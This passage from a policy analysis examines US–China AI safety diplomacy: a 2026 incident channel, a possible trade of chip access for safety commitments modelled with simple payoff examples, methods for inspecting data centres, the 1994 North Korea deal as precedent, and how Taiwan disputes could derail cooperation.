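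Another, simpler explanation for September is that the presidents needed results for a state visit, and agreeing to talk required little of either side. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the Washington summit "short on breakthroughs" and said continued contact between the leaders was perhaps its biggest result. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. The channel gave both governments something to announce before they had settled any details.

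Later events fit the second explanation better. If the Hugging Face attack had seriously alarmed both governments, they would have had good reason to settle the threshold and name staff quickly. More than two months after the announcement, neither had made any such arrangement public. They may have made arrangements secretly, as they might for a military line, but an incident channel has to involve companies, which would need some instructions. In the same period, the White House gave American AI companies tasks with deadlines under the voluntary accord. The incidents seem to have affected US domestic policy more than joint arrangements between Washington and Beijing.

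The governments most likely got the idea for the channel from the break-ins, which also made it easy to justify, and the summit determined when they announced it. Without the break-ins, they would probably still have agreed to a dialogue in September, because they had already agreed to one in May, but they might not have included a channel.

### What has either side stopped doing?

Neither government has said that it stopped training, releasing or using any AI system because of these agreements. The agreements do not require any company in either country to delay a model, and neither military is known to have withdrawn a weapon because of them. The table compares what each side conceded with what it kept.

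| Agreement | What Washington conceded | What Beijing conceded | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Nothing new, since it already had this policy | A declaration it had declined to endorse in Seoul | Both nuclear forces |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | A government forum for a topic Trump had played down | A narrow format alongside its work at the UN | Development and release of models |
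| Incident channel, September 2026 | A promise to share warnings | The same promise | Companies' reporting duties |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Possibly a limit on autonomous operations | Possibly the same limit | Existing weapons and policies |

China has moved its stated position slightly more than the United States has, mostly by accepting the nuclear declaration. It also seems to have stopped using safety talks to protest against chip controls. Its delegation did so in Geneva, but in 2026 China accepted Bessent's channel, which excludes export controls. The change may be smaller than it appears, because He Lifeng can now complain about chips in another session of the same trade talks.

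Washington did not ease its restrictions in return. BIS issued the remote-access rule six days after Bessent's speech about cooperation. Four days after the rule, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". On 1 December, MOFCOM listed the remote-access rule, the sanctions on start-ups and proposed limits on American investment in China among its grievances.

Beijing has complained that Washington promotes AI cooperation while restricting technology exports, but it has not made the safety talks conditional on ending those restrictions. In *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, the state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself but still called for more dialogue.

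## Could chip access be traded for safety commitments?

Beijing could offer to do more in the safety talks if Washington relaxed its chip controls. Analysts call this exchange "chips for safety" and have argued about it since at least 2024, but neither government is publicly known to have formally proposed it.

The 2024 Geneva talks may have come closest to such a trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says a deal of this kind was rejected that year, but doesn't say who proposed it. Before the meeting, a US official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies protecting American technology were "not up for negotiation", though Washington was willing to set up a channel to discuss them. Semafor reported that US officials also said Geneva was not the place to make deals. The Chinese delegates protested against the controls,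 but are not known to have said what they would give in return for lifting them.

When Washington reopened chip sales in 2025, it asked for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that Trump first demanded 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. Officials also mentioned rare earths, but not AI safety. When reporters asked Trump on 20 November 2026 whether he was considering easing the chip controls, he said the two countries were discussing "a very comprehensive deal" but gave no terms, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*. The deal could include safety commitments, but there is no public sign that it does.

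### How linking two issues can create a deal

Issue linkage means making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. It can produce a deal when each government values what it would receive more than what it would give up. Suppose that Washington would lose 3 units of value by allowing chip access, because the chips would help a military rival, and Beijing would gain 4. Beijing would lose 3 by accepting verified safety commitments, because they would delay its developers and let inspectors in, and Washington would gain 4. Trading one for the other would leave each government 1 unit better off.

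| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip access alone | −3 | +4 |
| Safety commitments alone | +4 | −3 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

Washington would refuse a deal that only gave China access to chips, and Beijing would refuse one that only required it to make safety commitments. If a deal included both, each side would gain 1 unit.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on which chips Washington offers. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so it may value them at much less than 4. If it values them at 2, the package would leave it worse off by 1, and it would refuse. A serious offer would probably have to include Blackwell chips or rented compute, and Washington would give up more by offering those.

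### Paying before the other side delivers

Chips can arrive within months, but a promise to test every new model has to hold for years. If Washington delivers all the chips first and can't recall them, it loses 3 for certain and gains 4 only if Beijing complies. If Beijing complies with probability p, Washington's expected net gain is 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. But once Beijing has the chips, it gets 4 by breaking its promise and only 1 by keeping it. Unless Beijing fears losing something else, Washington has little reason to expect a probability that high.

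Delivery in instalments makes the risk much smaller. Suppose Washington divides the chips into 12 equal shipments and sends each one only after inspectors confirm that Beijing has kept its promises since the last. A shipment costs Washington 0.25. If Beijing cheats from the start, Washington loses 0.25 and stops. If Beijing complies throughout, Washington gains 1 as before. Its expected gain is positive if

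p − 0.25 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p has to be above only 0.2. For n equal shipments, the threshold is 3/(n + 3).

Instalments also give Beijing a better reason to comply. By cheating immediately it would keep one shipment worth a third of a unit, compared with a gain of 1 from completing the deal. (With four shipments or fewer, cheating immediately would pay at least as well as completing it.)

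The last shipment is still a problem because, once it arrives, Beijing has no further shipments to lose by breaking its commitments. Washington can foresee this and withhold the last shipment, which weakens Beijing's reason to comply just before it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier shipment, back to the first. One solution is to have no fixed last shipment. A deal over rented compute could work this way, since a data centre can cut off a customer in any month.

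Beijing would also be taking a risk, because a Chinese developer that holds back a model for testing can't recover the lost time if Washington then stops chip sales. Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip without warning in April 2025, and Congress may soon make licences harder to grant.

American leaders have the same worry about China. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer as a reason to work on verification.

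### Can inspectors tell what a data centre has trained?

Sending chips in instalments protects Washington only if it learns of a violation before it sends the next shipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that a data centre's declared work is genuine and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work there or in a hidden data centre. The paper describes six methods for verifying projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

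| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors have to trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Engineers have yet to solve several technical problems |
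| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Loyal employees may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| Intelligence gathering | Each government spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

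Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but so far it is a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws. The recordings cover training, answering users and work unrelated to AI, and some contain training hidden inside work declared as serving users. This is the right kind of test, since a cheating operator would disguise its training the same way. But monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, run by people who want to fool the inspectors, is much harder than measuring one chip.

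Inspectors could also use compute accounting, which means adding up all the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a secret training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's feasibility as medium and notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be harmless repetition or the training of a second model.

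*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable" and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of auditing, which combines surprise visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, isn't yet feasible, according to the same study.

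Hidden chips are another difficulty. The control regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, depends on gathering chips into monitored facilities. But smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and the chips' owners have good reason not to declare them.

Inspectors would also have to judge what the models can do. Arms control inspectors sometimes had an easier task. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument that experts generally accept can yet distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

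McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says that any agreement constraining Chinese AI would be impossible to verify. This seems too strong for a limit on the largest training runs, which are hard to conceal, but it is much more accurate for a promise that developers will test their models carefully and act on the results. Washington would probably want that promise most.

Beijing might also refuse some of the methods even if they worked. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that testing H200s in the United States has already increased Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors (hidden means of access). A chip that logs its owner's work for foreign inspectors would be even harder for Beijing to accept.

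### Lasting deals and relative losses

Better verification would not remove every obstacle. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that when two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because a cheater has more to lose. But it is also harder to reach, because both sides will live with the terms for longer and have more reason to hold out for better ones.

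Suppose a deal would give each side 1 unit of benefit a year until a fixed date, and one government thinks it could get 1.5 a year by refusing for the first year. If the deal ends two years from now, accepting now brings 2 and holding out brings 1.5. If it ends ten years from now, accepting brings 10 and holding out brings 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. Both governments may reason this way, in which case neither gets anything while they wait.

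Washington and Beijing may keep extending their trade truce by short periods partly because neither side is then stuck with bad terms for long. But a chips-for-safety deal couldn't work in two-month extensions, because inspectors would need longer than that to get started.

A government may also turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more. Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, modeled this in 1988 by reducing a country's gain whenever its partner gains more. In the example above, both sides gain 1, so nothing is subtracted. But suppose Beijing would have done most of the safety testing anyway, so its commitments lower its payoff by only 1. It then gains 3 from the package while Washington gains 1. If Washington counts half of that difference as a loss, its gain falls to zero.

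China could realistically do safety testing without being offered chips. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described its results as similar to his company's. The more of this testing China does for its own reasons, the less chip access Washington should be willing to offer in exchange for it.

Sharing safety methods raises the same worry on a smaller scale. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Chips are a much harder case because they directly increase capability but improve safety only if the buyer uses them for that purpose.

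### The precedent of the 1994 deal with North Korea

The United States has tried a similar trade before, with a much weaker country. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze the reactors and the plutonium plant at Yongbyon that could have supplied a weapons programme. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

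The two governments divided the deal into stages. International inspectors monitored the freeze from the beginning. North Korea had to come into full compliance with its inspection agreement once builders had completed a significant part of the project, but before the key nuclear components arrived.

North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted about eight years, so trading oil for it did work for a time. But Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. Oil deliveries were often late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different way to make material for a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

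As the worked example suggests, delivering in instalments limited what North Korea had received when the deal collapsed. It had oil but no key reactor components. Inspection worked at the declared site but could not rule out a programme elsewhere, and a hidden data centre would present the same problem. A similar change in Congress could also come in January 2027. The comparison is weaker on incentives, because North Korea was short of energy and had few other suppliers, while China makes its own chips and has been turning American ones away.

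### Who would accept the trade?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is one of the few prominent Americans who favour considering a trade of chip access for safety commitments. He supported the chip controls in 2023 but now thinks they have failed, because China is only about six months behind the US. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, he said he wouldn't give the controls up unilaterally, but that loosening them to get a safety deal "would be a trade worth considering". He wants both governments to review models before release and to stop developers from publishing the most powerful ones for anyone to download. He argues that other countries would then have to go along, because none can build advanced AI independently.

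Mallaby bases his view of Chinese attitudes on an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, and he acknowledges these limits. His own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. There is also a tension in his argument, because if the controls hardly slow China down, Washington would give up little by lifting them, but Beijing would offer little in return.

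Baker and colleagues suggest a narrower exchange. If inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, Washington could protect its security without banning sales to whole countries. BIS already attaches conditions to H200 licences, so it could in principle also require safety testing, company by company, without a treaty. That would make the exchange much easier to start, but Washington would gain no influence over models that Chinese companies train on Huawei chips.

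Supporters of a negotiated slowdown want more than safety testing. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual slowdown. This reasoning follows the bargaining models, but a mutual slowdown would also limit American companies, and the president would have to agree to that.

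People who want to keep chip controls out of any deal disagree about what to do instead. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. Singer wants narrow talks on extreme risks but opposes relaxing controls in return for safety promises. McGuire would tighten the controls. Anthropic has also argued for tighter controls, partly on the grounds that a close race leaves companies and governments on both sides less time for safety.

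McGuire makes the most ambitious case. He thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then be frightened enough of American AI to negotiate seriously and keep its word. He led American policy on AI talks with China under Biden, so he has seen how Chinese negotiators behave. But his estimate of the future lead is a judgement, and Beijing might instead respond to a growing gap by putting still more money into its own chips and refusing to talk. Paul Triolo, an analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, similarly argues that treating Chinese progress as illicit will make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a small trial of McGuire's advice. In the three weeks since, Beijing has responded with warnings about trade and no new offer on safety, but it is too early to judge.

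China may also be unwilling to make such a trade. The Fudan researchers call chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks, and say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. If officials agree with them, Beijing wants Washington to lift the controls because it considers them unfair, and wouldn't want to make safety commitments in return. The researchers do expect phased talks on specific chip issues, which would at least be compatible with a trade made in stages.

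Some Chinese strategists distrust arms control itself. McGuire writes that Chinese military thinkers blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, an American who supports an AI deal, recalls a similar response in Beijing. When he told a Chinese counterpart about nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

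### Trump's refusal

In September 2026, Trump refused to slow American AI or open it up to China, which meant rejecting both halves of a possible bargain. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News.

Bessent has drawn a more useful conclusion from the US lead than Trump, who thinks it makes concessions unnecessary. Bessent thinks the lead makes talks possible. He told CNBC in May that he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is. The two views are compatible as long as the talks don't require concessions, and the SI Dialogue has roughly worked that way so far.

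Trump's position on chips leaves a little more room for a trade. On 20 November he said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He added that China would make its own if America refused to sell. Since he doesn't mind whether the chips are sold, he is unlikely to concede much to sell them, but he might include older ones in a larger deal. Given how few H200s Beijing has let in, this probably wouldn't be enough to persuade Beijing to accept inspections.

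McGuire thinks the September summit's results may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. On that view, China won't accept restrictions that would prevent that. In an AFP report in The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings also called a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". These views are untested because neither government has made a formal offer, but they fit everything the two governments have agreed so far.

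### The Taiwan link

Beijing already links separate issues in its dealings with Washington, and its main condition is Taiwan. It regards the self-governing island as Chinese territory and objects to American arms sales and official visits there. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the whole relationship, according to China's foreign ministry.

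China has carried out this kind of threat before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. These suspensions show that Beijing will stop cooperating on a shared danger because of an unrelated dispute. Such disputes don't rule out all cooperation, though. The climate talks resumed within months, and Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024.

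A chips-for-safety deal would face the same risk. Suppose Washington sees a 90% chance that Beijing intends to comply and a 20% chance that a quarrel over Taiwan ends the inspections early on. The probability of compliance is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just under the 0.75 that Washington needs if it delivers all the chips at once. If it split the delivery into 12 shipments, 0.72 would be more than enough, but Beijing could threaten before each one to suspend the inspections unless Washington cancelled an arms sale.
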